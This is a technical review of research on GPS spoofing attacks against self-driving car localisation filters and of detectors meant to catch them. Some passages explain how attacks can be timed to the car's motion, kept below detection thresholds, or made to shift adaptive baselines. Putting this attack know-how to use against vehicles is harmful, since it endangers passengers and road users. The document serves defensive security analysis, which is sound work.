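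The evidence that other filters are vulnerable is weaker. The attack succeeded every time on two open designs for general robotics, but most random attacks on them also succeeded. Their ordinary errors, 1.2 and 1.9 m, were already larger than the distance needed to leave a local road. The weakness follows from the general design of Kalman filters, but the researchers could not tell whether companies such as Waymo had built in protection against it. The attack does not apply to Tesla's Autopilot, which, according to the project page, keeps its lane mainly by camera and relies on a human driver to take over.

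### The effect of the car's motion

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, examined the car's own motion, which Shen and colleagues had found unimportant. They generated noise-free sensor data for cars standing still, cruising, accelerating or turning, so that any difference between the cases had to come from the motion. They fed the data to their own filter, which tracks 15 quantities, including position, velocity, orientation and the biases of the inertial sensors.

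As the car accelerated harder, the filter gave GPS positions more weight, partly because its own prediction became less certain. If the estimated orientation is slightly wrong, the filter assigns some of the measured acceleration to the wrong direction, and the resulting velocity error grows with the acceleration.

A constant false offset also had a larger effect at higher speeds. The error was 21% below the expected value at 1 m/s and 15% above it at 15 m/s. It levelled off at speeds beyond that. Changing only the rate of turn made little difference.

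This dependence on motion came from the filter's use of GPS velocity. When the researchers removed that input, the error was about 17% above the expected value at every acceleration they tried. They describe a simulated attack that changed only the GPS position, so the velocity stayed correct and may have limited the error at low speeds. A spoofed receiver could also report a false velocity, so the size of the effect may be different in a real attack.

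Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of speed, using real data from a car driving at 0.5 to 4.5 m/s. In Apollo's filter, too, the same false readings caused larger errors at higher speeds, but the effect was modest, with all errors between roughly 4.6 and 5.2 m. Their simulation predicted these errors to within 1.3% on average.

The researchers then timed attacks to coincide with acceleration or steady cruising, and tested three filters: Apollo's, their own, and Shenlan, an open-source design. According to the project page for *The Ghost Navigator*, Shenlan uses no GPS velocity, while the other two do. On one Apollo dataset, attacks during acceleration moved the position estimate past the off-road distance in 98% of attempts and past the oncoming-lane distance in 92.7%. During cruising, the rates were 91% and 85%. On the other datasets and filters, every attempt succeeded. But the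 researchers had first searched each scenario for the moment when the attack worked best and made all 100 attempts at that moment, so these rates do not apply to an arbitrary moment in a drive.

A direct comparison with FusionRipper is more informative. Both attacks ran on the same dataset, with errors added to the false signals.

| Attack | Off-road success | Average time | Oncoming-lane success | Average time |
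|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed to the car's motion | 82.0% | 16.6 s | 73.5% | 21.8 s |
| FusionRipper | 59.5% | 20.2 s | 45.5% | 24.5 s |

The times for FusionRipper also varied much more, and some attacks took nearly 80 seconds. Attacks that waited for a suitable motion took at most 32 seconds. That leaves little time for a detector that adds up evidence, since it gets only 16 or 17 GPS readings in 16.6 seconds.

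In a further test, the attack always succeeded with the smallest initial false offsets and never with the largest. Zhang and colleagues explain that a small initial offset lets the filter adapt smoothly to the false positions. This supports the basic idea of a gradual attack, although here too the offset then grew exponentially.

The team also tested a real vehicle running Apollo, on a closed road at 1 to 4 m/s. They altered the GPS data inside the vehicle rather than transmitting false signals. The vehicle hit obstacles at the side of the road, both when starting off and when turning. The study gives no success rate for these runs, and the vehicle's top speed was 4.5 m/s. The runs show that the planning and steering software did not stop the error from reaching the wheels.

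### Checking the estimate against the lane

Shen and colleagues considered several defences. A receiver can look for spoofing by checking the strength or direction of satellite signals, but attackers with more advanced equipment can defeat some of these checks. Cryptographic authentication would prevent an attacker from forging signals, but it requires changes to satellites and receivers, and an attacker could still record and replay genuine signals. Better LiDAR matching would make uncertain periods rarer, but it would need a breakthrough, and the researchers saw no sign of one. For the short term, they recommended checking the car's estimated position against lane markings seen by a camera, which most self-driving cars already have.

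Members of the same group built and tested such a check, called LD³. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, calculate the car's distance from the centre of the lane in two ways, from the fused position on a map and from the camera. A cumulative test then adds up the disagreement:

S = max(0, S + |disagreement| − 0.6 m)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds 0.1 m. In normal driving, the two distances always agreed to within 0.6 m.

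The researchers ran FusionRipper from 562 starting points in four recordings. Without a defence, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time. LD³ detected every attack and raised no false alarms. When it raised the alarm, the error averaged less than 0.5 m and no car had touched a lane line. SAVIOR, a detector that predicts motion from physics and was designed for drones and small rovers, did only slightly better than random guessing on the same recordings.

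With these settings, however, LD³ accumulates very little. A single disagreement above 0.7 m triggers the alarm, as does a short run between 0.6 and 0.7 m, but a disagreement of 0.5 m can last the whole journey without adding to S. The test works because the camera is an independent reference and take-over soon produces a large error. The researchers chose the settings on the same four recordings they used to measure performance, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how many would occur in thousands of hours of driving.

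The detector may also react later to a slow attack than these results suggest. The recorded cars had driven normally, so the researchers had to simulate how a car would respond to the attack. They moved the fused position to one side and the camera's measurement the same distance to the other, which doubled the disagreement between them. In one example, the alarm came at an error of 0.36 m, when the two disagreed by about 0.72 m. During a slow attack on a real car, the steering would keep the fused position near the centre of the lane, and only the camera would show the drift. The alarm would then not come until the car was 0.6 to 0.7 m off centre.

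This fits the researchers' own analysis, in which an attacker who knows the detector can move the car by at most 0.7 m without triggering an alarm if the camera makes no errors. That is just enough to touch the line in the lanes of the four recordings. In a 2.7 m lane, the car would be about 40 cm over the line but still on the road. An attacker who could also predict the camera's rare large errors could reach 1.29 m, but the researchers consider this unrealistic.

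An alarm is useful only if the car can then stop safely. In one highway recording, when the car braked but kept steering by the false position, more than 75% of the attacks still reached the off-road distance after LD³ had detected them. LD³ therefore combines the camera and the fused position while the car brakes, and gives less weight to whichever has recently shown the larger deviation from the centre of the lane. With this method, every car stopped inside its lane.

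The team also tried the system on a full-sized vehicle in a car park, again with simulated false positions. At 4 m/s, the vehicle with LD³ stopped about 5 cm from the lane centre on average. Without LD³, it was 2.59 m off centre when the researchers stopped it by remote control. The lane position came from a map, so the test checked the response but not the camera.

LD³ needs visible lane markings, and the researchers switch it off at intersections. They calculate that only 15 of 1,813 attacks reached their goal where there were no markings. An attacker who deceived the camera and GPS together might avoid detection, but the researchers knew of no such attack.

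### Adding up the disagreement between LiDAR and GPS

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the LiDAR and GPS positions directly instead. They also warn that monitoring the filter's internal state may not reveal an attack that builds up in small steps. They tested neither defence. None of these studies ran a cumulative test on the disagreement between LiDAR and GPS, so we can only infer what it would have detected.

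Such a test could react earlier than LD³, which can react only once the fused position has begun to move. False GPS readings shift the filter's prediction, but they do not shift a LiDAR position unless the map matching starts from the false estimate. The full false offset would therefore appear in the disagreement between the GPS and LiDAR positions from the first false reading, before the car had drifted.

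How soon an alarm would follow depends on the ordinary disagreement between the two sensors. Suppose that these disagreements are independent from one reading to the next, with a standard deviation of σ, and that the designer accepts one false alarm in 100,000 GPS readings. A CUSUM that keeps the direction of the disagreement, with its allowance matched to the size of the offset, would have these average detection delays according to a standard approximation:

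| Constant false offset | Average detection delay |
|---|---|
| 2 σ | 6 s |
| 1 σ | 21 s |
| 0.5 σ | 73 s |

An offset of 1 σ or more would therefore probably cause an alarm before the average FusionRipper attack succeeded, but an offset of 0.5 σ probably would not. A CUSUM of squared disagreements ignores their direction and would be slower. With an allowance of 1.05, it would need more than 100 seconds to detect an offset of 1 σ.

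Real sensors would make these delays longer, because reflected signals can push GPS positions to the same side for many readings in a row. LD³ doesn't check GPS directly because its readings are so noisy. LiDAR is also least reliable in some of the periods when take-over is most likely. If the test allows for that by scaling the disagreement to the reported uncertainty, it becomes less sensitive in those periods.

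The filter could also count how often it rejects LiDAR positions and raise an alarm after several rejections in a row. If 5% of correct LiDAR positions failed the outlier test independently, the chance of five in a row failing would be about three in ten million. Apollo receives five LiDAR positions a second, so the filter could detect within about a second that the sensors contradict each other. In practice, failures cluster where the map is out of date, so the designer would have to require a longer run. The alarm would come only after GPS had taken over, but perhaps early enough for the car to begin stopping. Neither the alarm nor the disagreement between LiDAR and GPS would identify the faulty sensor.

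### Driving on after detection

Stopping in a lane is dangerous, particularly on a highway. In *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation Against GPS Spoofing Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) aim to keep the car driving. They designed an attack that passes the chi-squared test and takes the car off the road. To detect it, they use an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier readings. After an alarm, a second filter calculates the car's sideways position from the camera and a map. They tested the method in the Carla driving simulator and on a dataset of real drives, and report that their detector performed better than existing ones.

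Shen and colleagues warned in 2020 that correcting the position with a camera would be another fusion problem, open to the same kind of take-over. Chen and colleagues reduce that risk by having the car switch to the camera and map once it detects an attack. The protection depends on early detection, because the car follows the false position until then.

### What the companies did

Before publishing FusionRipper, Shen and colleagues contacted 29 companies that were developing or testing self-driving cars. By August 2020, 17 had replied that they were investigating, and one of these was working on a fix, according to UC Irvine's *Security Vulnerability in Self-Driving Cars Unveils Achilles Heel of Sensor Fusion* (2020). The researchers had heard that a few companies already used some protection against GPS spoofing, which would make the attack harder but not impossible. In January 2021, Shen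 and colleagues repeated these figures and advised companies that had begun testing without safety drivers to bring the drivers back.

Zhang and colleagues also informed the developers of the affected system before publishing their results in 2025. They write that Apollo used this filter from version 2.0 to 10.0, and their attacks on it still succeeded five years after the first warning.

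## One-metre GPS steps against an adaptive threshold

Camera checks need lane markings, and LiDAR checks need an accurate map. A car can also check GPS against its own speedometer and gyroscope, which a GPS spoofer does not control. Mohammadi and colleagues propose an adaptive detector that compares the car's displacement, the distance it moves between readings, across these sensors. They report that it flagged every false reading in 25 simulated attacks, although each step was too small to exceed their fixed threshold. But the detector checks each reading separately. It caught these steps because its limit was tighter, and smaller steps would pass.

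### The recordings and the fixed thresholds

The test data come from the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, recorded in a conventional car on suburban, city and highway roads in the San Francisco Bay Area. Mohammadi and colleagues added false positions to the recordings afterwards, so the experiment tests detection but not how a car would react.

The car had an unusually accurate receiver that used differential GPS, which corrects satellite-based positions using a fixed ground station. Dasgupta, Rahman and colleagues (2021) used the same dataset in *Sensor Fusion-based GNSS Spoofing Attack Detection Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* and put the receiver's largest error at 10 cm. With an ordinary receiver, a designer would probably have to set looser limits.

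Mohammadi and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the car's displacement, using 70% of 120,000 clean samples for training and the rest for testing. Its inputs are the last ten values of the speed, the sine and cosine of the heading, and the time between samples, and its outputs are the displacement along the x and y axes. The dataset has 100 samples a second and the comparison with GPS uses every tenth one, so the detector gets ten displacement errors a second.

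The system has a displacement threshold of 1.79 m and a speed threshold of 2.91 m/s, each set at the largest difference in clean data. A difference of 1.79 m is surprisingly large for a tenth of a second, since a car has to travel at 64 km/h to cover that distance. Ordinary noise in a receiver accurate to 10 cm cannot explain it, and a recording glitch or a very poor prediction is more likely. A threshold set at the maximum depends entirely on the worst clean reading, which here was high enough to let large false steps go undetected.

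Dasgupta and colleagues had calculated a threshold of only 14.46 cm by adding the largest error of their prediction network to the largest error of the receiver. This is about a twelfth of the other threshold, but it applies to a much shorter interval, because they check every GPS reading and give the rate as 120 readings a second. Converted to speeds, the two thresholds allow almost the same false motion, 17.4 m/s for theirs and 17.9 m/s for the other.

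Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that a spoofer can escape the displacement check by keeping each shift within the threshold. So they also compare GPS with the speedometer, to see whether the car is standing still, and with the steering angle, to see whether it is turning. Neither comparison is likely to catch a slow sideways drift on a straight road.

### The attack and the adaptive limit

In the simulated gradual attack, Mohammadi and colleagues shifted the GPS position by one metre along each axis, or 1.41 m in total, in each of 101 consecutive steps. The final error was about 141 m. Every step was below 1.79 m, but a car on a local road leaves the road after drifting 0.895 m, so a single step already exceeds the error that matters for lane keeping. The attack is more like putting the car on the wrong street than gradually moving it out of its lane.

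The detector is a modified version of DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed data points into clusters and treats isolated points as noise. The modified version has only one cluster, for normal driving, and no minimum number of points. What remains is a limit around a running mean. If x is the latest displacement error, μ the running mean and σ the running standard deviation, the detector raises an alarm when

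|x − μ| > 5σ

If the reading passes, the detector updates both values:

new μ = μ + (x − μ)/n

new σ² = ((n − 1) × σ² + (x − μ)²)/n

The starting values come from 120,000 clean readings, so n is 120,000. The published algorithm never increases n, so every new reading has a weight of 1/120,000. Three standard deviations would cover 99.73% of normally distributed errors, but Mohammadi and colleagues chose five to allow for earlier attacks or anomalies that the detector might have missed.

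### Results that do not fit together

Each type of attack was simulated five times on each of five recordings. The simulations covered the small steps and three attacks with large errors. In a turn-by-turn attack, GPS shows a false route while the car is moving. In a stop attack, it shows a stationary car as moving, and in an overshoot attack, it shows a moving car as stationary. Sensitivity is the share of false readings that raised an alarm, and specificity is the share of genuine readings that did not.

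| Attack | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn | 98.62% | 100% | 98.62% |
| Stop | 99.96% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Overshoot | 99.88% | 99.16% | 100% |
| Repeated small steps | 98.38% | 100% | 99.18% |

The large attacks varied at random in size, duration and timing. The small steps were the same size in all 25 runs, so those runs provide little evidence about other step sizes.

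The last row cannot be right, because its accuracy is lower than both its sensitivity and its specificity. Accuracy is the share of all readings that the detector judged correctly, so it is a weighted average of the other two and must lie between them. Averaging over the runs does not explain the discrepancy. If sensitivity was 100% in every run, accuracy was at least as high as specificity in every run, and therefore also on average. The specificity may be a misprint. A value of 98.18% would fit the reported accuracy if about 11% of the readings were false.

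At ten readings a second, a specificity of 99.18% gives one false alarm about every 12 seconds of normal driving, and 98.18% gives one every five or six seconds. If the errors were normally distributed, a limit of five standard deviations would give one about every 48 hours. Either the errors without an attack must include far more outliers than a normal distribution would, or the test recordings must differ from the data behind the baseline.

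### Why the detector caught the steps

The published results don't include the standard deviation (σ) of the clean errors, but they do limit how large it can be. A step of 1.41 m raises an alarm only if 5σ is below 1.41 m, so σ can be at most 0.28 m, assuming the mean error is near zero. A higher mean in the direction of the step would lower this limit. Noise will sometimes cancel part of a false step, so σ would probably have to be below about 0.17 m for all of the roughly 2,500 steps in the 25 runs to raise alarms.

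The adaptive limit was therefore below 1.41 m, compared with 1.79 m for the fixed threshold. This difference is enough to explain the adaptive detector's success, and it also helps explain the false alarms. The clean reading that set the fixed threshold was at least 6.3 standard deviations from zero, so the adaptive detector would have flagged it.

Adaptation contributed almost nothing to detecting the steps. The detector learns only from readings it accepts, and it accepted none of the false ones, so they did not change the limit. Even in normal driving, a minute of readings makes up only 0.5% of the baseline. A fixed limit at five standard deviations would have caught the same steps, but Mohammadi and colleagues did not test one.

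The steps that matter for lane keeping are far below either limit. A false position that drifts 0.895 m sideways over 20 seconds moves 4.5 mm between readings. The detector would flag that only if σ were below 1 mm, but the receiver alone can be off by 10 cm. A CUSUM that adds up signed errors would help against larger steps. Over 101 readings with independent errors, the same five-standard-deviation limit would catch steps about a tenth the size of those it catches in a single reading. With σ at 0.17 m, that is still 8 or 9 cm per reading. Speed and heading allow only dead reckoning, so detecting a slow drift within the lane needs an independent position reference, such as a camera.

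### A false speed of 14 metres per second

It is also doubtful that the simulated steps would have passed the fixed tests, because one of them compares speeds. A shift of 1.41 m between two readings a tenth of a second apart corresponds to a false velocity of 14.1 m/s, nearly five times the speed threshold of 2.91 m/s. If the steps came with every raw sample, a hundredth of a second apart, the false velocity would be 141 m/s and the displacement error would be about 14 m per comparison, so the attack would fail the displacement test as well. Each step would have to be spread over about half a second to stay within the speed threshold.

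Mohammadi and colleagues do not give the time between steps. They may have changed only the coordinates and left the recorded GPS speed unchanged. If so, the speed test would have had nothing to detect, but the positions would not match the recorded speed, and a simple comparison of the two would expose the attack without any other sensor.

An attack that stayed below both thresholds could add at most 29 cm per reading in the car's direction of travel. The adaptive detector would catch that only if σ were below 6 cm, and the results don't show whether it was. Such an attack would have been a harder test than the 1.41 m steps. Even the speed threshold is loose for a car in a lane, since an error growing at 2.91 m/s reaches 0.895 m in about a third of a second.

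### How far false readings can shift the baseline

The adaptive detector adds any false readings it accepts to its baseline. Its running mean follows the formula that Kloft and Laskov analysed for a memory of fixed length n, so i false readings can shift the mean by at most i/n times the limit.

If σ starts at its ceiling of 0.28 m, the limit is 1.41 m. Over 101 readings, the mean shifts by 1.2 mm, less than a thousandth of the limit. Over an hour of driving, which has 36,000 readings, the mean shifts by 42 cm, or 30% of the limit. If n grew with every reading, the shift after an hour would still be 37 cm, because the 120,000 starting readings outweigh the new ones in either case.

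Kloft and Laskov's result assumes a fixed limit, but here the standard deviation adapts too. An ordinary reading contributes about σ² to the running average of squares, while a reading at the limit contributes 25σ². Each false reading at the limit therefore multiplies σ² by about 1 + 24/n. After 101 readings, the limit is only 1% wider, but the growth compounds, and after an hour it is 37 times as wide, at about 52 m.

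The fixed threshold stops this because the system applies it first and passes on only errors below 1.79 m. An attacker could still widen the adaptive limit to 1.79 m in less than four minutes. The adaptive limit would then add no protection against errors in that direction.

| Worst case | Shift of the mean after 101 readings | After one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Limit stays at 1.41 m | 1.2 mm | 42 cm |
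| Limit widens, no fixed threshold | 1.2 mm | 4.2 m |
| Limit widens, fixed threshold of 1.79 m | 1.2 mm | 46 cm |

For a car that follows GPS, this danger is mostly theoretical. Readings at the limit would shift the reported position by 14 m every second, so the attacker would force the car off the road long before the baseline moved noticeably and would have no need to retrain the detector.

The baseline is so hard to shift because n is large. Kloft and Laskov also suggest a large n as a compromise for detectors with a fixed-length memory, but it makes the detector adapt slowly. After an hour, about three quarters of the baseline still comes from the original clean data, so the detector would hardly respond if a car left open country for streets with poor reception. With a memory of one minute, or 600 readings, it could respond. But then the same 101 false readings, which take ten seconds,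 could widen the adaptive limit sevenfold if no fixed threshold stopped them.

Kloft and Laskov also examine a safeguard that does not depend on the length of the memory. As false data shift the baseline, more genuine readings fall outside the limit and trigger alarms, so the designer can stop the learning when the alarm rate rises. During GPS spoofing, however, there may be no genuine readings until the attack ends, so the warning would come too late.

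### Past motion and past errors

The same group published a companion paper in 2025, *Detection of multiple small biased GPS spoofing attacks on autonomous vehicles using time series analysis*. Mohammadi and colleagues cite it as a source for their displacement network, but do not say whether the companion paper's detector accumulates evidence. The displacement network uses ten past samples of speed and heading to predict the next displacement, but these samples contain no record of how far GPS disagreed with earlier predictions. A time-series method accumulates evidence of a gradual attack only if those earlier disagreements affect the alarm. They do in detectors that track the mismatch between GPS and the car's motion over a window, such as the one Sabir, Pang and Ashraf propose in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

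## Learned detectors that accumulate evidence of GPS spoofing

A neural network can learn from recordings how GPS errors develop during an attack, so the designer does not have to choose a formula for adding them up. Sabir and colleagues trained one that examines the last ten readings. A second paper, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026), describes a similar network that receives a running sum of past disagreements between GPS and the vehicle's motion. Without the sum, the detector missed most of the spoofed readings in its main test, which is direct evidence that accumulation helps against real spoofing signals. However, the best-documented attack in these recordings was abrupt, so the sum may have worked partly by retaining a large error instead of adding up small ones.

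### Comparing two displacements

Both detectors compare the distance and direction the vehicle moved according to GPS with the movement its onboard sensors imply:

residual = GPS displacement − displacement from onboard motion

The ten-reading detector calculates the second term as the vehicle's velocity times the time between readings. Both detectors then scale the residual by its expected uncertainty, so a 1 m disagreement counts for less when the sensors are noisy.

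Because the residual compares displacements, it is nonzero only while the offset between the false and true positions is changing. If the GPS position jumps by 1 m and keeps that offset, the residual is 1 m for one reading and then returns to zero. A steady drift produces the same small residual at every reading.

The detectors also use the residual's first difference (its change since the last reading) and second difference (the change in that change). During a steady drift, both are zero apart from noise. If the drift speeds up, the first difference stays positive. A single glitch produces a large change in one direction and then another in the opposite direction, so the differences can help separate glitches from lasting disagreement. But they are noisier than the residual. If errors are independent, the first difference's typical error is 1.4 times the residual's, and the second difference's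 is 2.4 times.

### A running sum that forgets

The running-sum detector squares the scaled residual and subtracts a normal level and a tolerance. The remainder, q, goes into a sum a:

q = squared residual − normal level − tolerance

a = max(0, ρ × a + q)

The normal level is the median in genuine training data, and ρ is the fraction of the old sum that the detector keeps. When ρ equals 1, this is CUSUM, while a smaller ρ gradually reduces the weight of older evidence. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* lists CUSUM and the exponentially weighted moving average as separate detectors with memory. This sum combines the allowance and floor at zero from CUSUM with the moving average's gradual discounting of older data.

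Forgetting lets the sum recover after poor reception and makes the tolerance less critical. For normally distributed errors in two directions, the squared residual has an average of 2 but a median of 1.39. Under the condition in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, a sum with ρ = 1 would therefore drift upwards on clean data unless the tolerance were above 0.61, the difference between the two.

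The disadvantage is that a small excess can no longer build up indefinitely. If every reading adds the same q, the sum levels off at q/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.95 and q at 0.5, it never passes 10, whereas CUSUM would reach 10 after 20 readings and keep growing. Suppose that a designer set an alarm threshold τ directly on this sum. A zero-alarm attacker could then hold the squared residual at

b + (1 − ρ) × τ

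where b is the normal level plus the tolerance. With ρ at 1, this is the CUSUM limit, b. With ρ at 0, it is b + τ, and the sum has become a single-reading test.

Like other tests that square the residual, this sum is poor at detecting slow drifts. Suppose that GPS and the motion sensors typically disagree by 0.5 m per second in each direction. A false position that drifts 0.895 m sideways in 20 seconds adds 4.5 cm to each residual, which raises the average squared residual from 2 to about 2.008. No workable tolerance is tight enough to detect that increase. A sum of the signed residuals could reveal the false drift, but that sum is the distance between the GPS position and dead reckoning, so it also includes the motion sensors' own drift.

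### What the network does

The network receives the residual, its differences, q, the logarithm of 1 + a, and a marker for whether a valid comparison was possible. It is a "liquid" neural network, meaning the speed at which its memory changes depends on the input. It outputs a probability of spoofing for each reading, and the detector raises an alarm when this probability is above a threshold for eight readings in a row.

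The ten-reading detector has separate liquid networks for the residual and its two differences, and combines their outputs. It has no running sum, and its memory starts empty for every window, so nothing older than ten readings can affect the result. Its inputs include information about GPS signal quality. A single reading with a probability of at least 0.5 counts as a detection.

### The recorded attacks

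Both papers use the AV-GPS dataset from *GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues, 2024), which was recorded in Tucson, Arizona, with a one-tenth-scale rover. The rover weighed 2.5 kg, drove at about 1 m/s and logged data once a second. The dataset contains 65 rounds, each 300 seconds long, in which the rover's receiver was exposed to real spoofing signals, and 180 rounds of normal driving.

| Recordings | Genuine readings | Spoofed readings | Structure |
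|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, university campus | 46,287 | 15,755 | Genuine and spoofed data from separate sessions |
| Dataset 2, park with trees | 5,184 | 1,706 | Genuine and spoofed data from separate sessions |
| Dataset 3, university campus | 231 | 405 | One continuous drive with two attacks |

These are Sabir and colleagues' counts. Abrar and colleagues classify 500 more readings as genuine in Dataset 1, and 10 more in Dataset 3.

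The attack that Abrar and colleagues plot in detail was far from gradual. The rover's recorded speed reached 80 m/s, and its recorded distance from the planned path passed 740 m, then returned to around zero after 35 seconds. The receiver lost all its satellites and the rover stopped, while the map showed it travelling to the false location. Other rounds may have been less extreme, but Abrar and colleagues leave stealthier attacks to future work.

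A small truck cannot drive at 80 m/s, so the recorded speed must have come at least partly from the spoofed receiver. Sabir and colleagues assume that the spoofer cannot influence the motion measurements. If their motion estimate used this speed, it was not an independent reference during the attacks.

Abrar and colleagues' own detector, GPS-IDS, classifies each reading separately. They trained a small neural network on Dataset 1 and tested it on all three datasets, where its F1 scores were between 0.948 and 0.990. F1 combines the share of spoofed readings that the detector flags with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Such high scores suggest that the attacks could be detected from individual readings. But the inputs probably included the GPS coordinates, so the network may partly have learned where the false locations were.

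Sabir and colleagues rebuilt five of the GPS-IDS classifiers and kept each stretch of driving entirely within the training, validation or test data. On average, the same type of neural network now reached an F1 of only 0.74 and flagged 55% of genuine readings. The new split cannot fully explain these poor results, because Datasets 2 and 3 were already separate from the training data in the original test. The rebuilt inputs also differed from the originals. The classifiers' results are therefore weaker evidence that the attacks were abrupt than the plotted jump is.

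### Removing the running sum

Sabir and colleagues trained the running-sum detector on one part of Dataset 1, chose its settings on another and tested it on the rest. They then applied it unchanged to Datasets 2 and 3, and repeated the whole procedure without the running sum.

| Test data | Spoofed readings flagged, with sum | Without sum | Genuine readings flagged, with sum | Without sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
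| Dataset 1 | 84.8% | 12.0% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Dataset 2 | 95.4% | about 82% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Dataset 3 | 83.0% | about 35% | 12.7% | 3.9% |

The two approximate figures follow from the published F1 scores and false-alarm rates. On Dataset 1, the detector without the sum found only half of the attacks, and its average detection delay rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds. The average excludes missed attacks, so the increase understates how much performance declined. However, Dataset 1 may contain only two attacks, in which case the detector missed just one. At the second location, removing the sum did much less harm.

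The alarm threshold exaggerates the difference on Dataset 1. Without the sum, the detector raised fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold would have caught more spoofed readings. A fairer comparison is the probability that a random spoofed reading scores higher than a random genuine one, which does not depend on the threshold. Without the sum, this probability still fell substantially, from 0.993 to 0.881, where 0.5 would be guessing.

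With only the current residual and the marker for valid data, the same measure was 0.728. Adding q and the two differences raised it to 0.881, while adding the running sum instead raised it to 0.983.

Removing only the differences left the measure at 0.988, but the detector then flagged 33% of genuine readings. It still ranked the readings almost as well, so most of those false alarms probably came from a threshold that suited the validation data but not the test data.

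The network's own memory did not make up for the missing sum. Simpler classifiers without memory did well when they received the sum. A basic neural network reached 0.983 on the same measure. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, flagged 88.1% of spoofed readings, more than the full detector did, with a false-alarm rate of 0.52%. However, XGBoost took longer to raise an alarm, 14.5 seconds on average. Neither paper tests a plain threshold on the running sum, so it is unknown how much the network adds to an ordinary cumulative test.

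The full detector's short delay is weak evidence of how well it detects gradual attacks. A version that received only the valid-data marker, without the residual, also had a delay of 3.5 seconds, and it flagged 98% of genuine readings. So 3.5 seconds is probably the shortest average delay that the rule of eight consecutive readings allows on this test. The full detector apparently recognized the attacks almost from their first readings.

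### Adding up small errors or remembering a large one

The running sum can raise the detection rate by adding up disagreements too small to notice individually, or by keeping a record of one large disagreement after GPS and the motion sensors agree again.

The plotted attack would produce the second effect. Once the false position stops moving and the rover stands still, both displacements and the residual are zero. The readings are still spoofed, but only a detector that retains evidence of the jump can detect this. Suppose GPS jumps 80 m between two readings, the typical error is 0.5 m, ρ is 0.95 and b is 2. The squared residual is then 25,600, and the sum takes about two minutes to return to zero even if every later residual is zero.

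In the plotted round, the large error lasted about 35 seconds of a 300-second attack, or 12%. Without the sum, the detector flagged 12.0% of the spoofed readings in Dataset 1. The match may be a coincidence, since the plot shows only one round. The 166-second delay also fits poorly, because a detector without the sum should still flag a large jump immediately. Both effects may have contributed, and the published results cannot separate them. Testing an attack with a small, constant drift would separate them, because there would be no jump for the sum to carry forward.

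Keeping evidence of a GPS jump is useful, since a car should not rely on its GPS again just because the false position has started to move plausibly. This protects against an abrupt attack, but it does not show that the detector could find a gradual one.

### New locations and an older detector

The continuous drive in Dataset 3 allows a comparison with the rover's existing Kalman-filter check, which did better overall.

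| Detector | Delay, attack 1 | Delay, attack 2 | Average delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running-sum detector | 16 s | 54 s | 35.0 s | 29 readings, in two episodes |
| Kalman-filter check | 22 s | 29 s | 25.5 s | None |

The existing check is part of ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot that controlled the rover. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, it stops the vehicle when at least two of the filter's uncertainty measures, for compass, position and velocity, stay above a limit for one second. A sudden GPS jump without a matching acceleration is the documentation's example of something that raises these measures. A check designed for such jumps could be expected to do well on this dataset, but its result does not show how well it detects slow drifts.

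ArduPilot's filter first rejects GPS positions that are too far from its prediction, but if the disagreement continues for long enough, it resets its estimate to the GPS position. This helps a vehicle recover when its own estimate is wrong. During spoofing, however, the filter eventually accepts the false position, whereas in a cumulative test the same persistent disagreement leads to an alarm.

The running-sum detector flagged most spoofed readings at the second location but missed one of the four attacks there. Sabir and colleagues retrained it five times from different random starting points, and each version missed one attack in four. The five versions averaged a 10% false-alarm rate on Dataset 3, which would make the detector unusable in a vehicle that stops at every alarm.

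The ten-reading detector also raised more false alarms in the park. Sabir and colleagues compared it with four standard sequence networks, all trained on Dataset 1 and tested on Dataset 2 without adjustment.

| Network | F1 | Genuine readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.878 | 9.0% |
| Transformer | 0.876 | 9.1% |
| LSTM | 0.859 | 10.5% |
| Ten-reading liquid detector | 0.837 | 12.6% |
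| GRU | 0.831 | 13.1% |

On Dataset 1, the liquid detector was slightly ahead, with an F1 of 0.954 against 0.948 for the convolutional network. In the park, where trees partly blocked the satellite signals, the liquid detector wrongly flagged one genuine reading in eight as spoofed, and three of the four simpler networks did better. All five caught more than 99.8% of the spoofed readings, and their scores separated spoofed from genuine readings almost perfectly, so any of them would have made few errors with a different threshold. But a designer cannot choose that threshold without data from the new location.

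On the two attacks in Dataset 3, the ten-reading detector responded after only four and three seconds, much faster than the running-sum detector. Not having to wait for eight consecutive readings accounts for up to seven seconds of the difference. Its information about signal quality may account for more, because the plotted attack made the receiver lose its satellites. An attack that disturbed reception less would give the detector less evidence. Delays this short also depend on when each attack is considered to have started, and the two research teams' labels for this drive differ by ten readings.

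### Ten readings or thirty

The earlier calculations suggest that a longer window should catch weaker attacks, provided they last for the whole window. Sabir and colleagues tested four window lengths on Dataset 1.

| Window | F1 | Genuine readings flagged | Spoofed readings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 readings | 0.937 | 1.15% | 6.0% |
| 10 readings | 0.954 | 0.86% | 4.3% |
| 20 readings | 0.953 | 0.84% | 4.5% |
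| 30 readings | 0.948 | 0.92% | 5.0% |

Increasing the length from 5 to 10 readings helped, but the differences between 10, 20 and 30 are too small to show which length is best. When the same team retrained the running-sum detector, its F1 on Dataset 1 typically varied by 0.007 between runs, which is more than the gap between 10 and 30 readings.

Longer windows probably brought no benefit because of how the team prepared the data. They cut Dataset 1 wherever the label changed and kept only windows that lay within one piece. Every window was therefore entirely genuine or entirely spoofed, and the network only had to tell the two apart. If ten seconds of spoofed data already look clearly different from ten seconds of normal driving, another twenty seconds add little.

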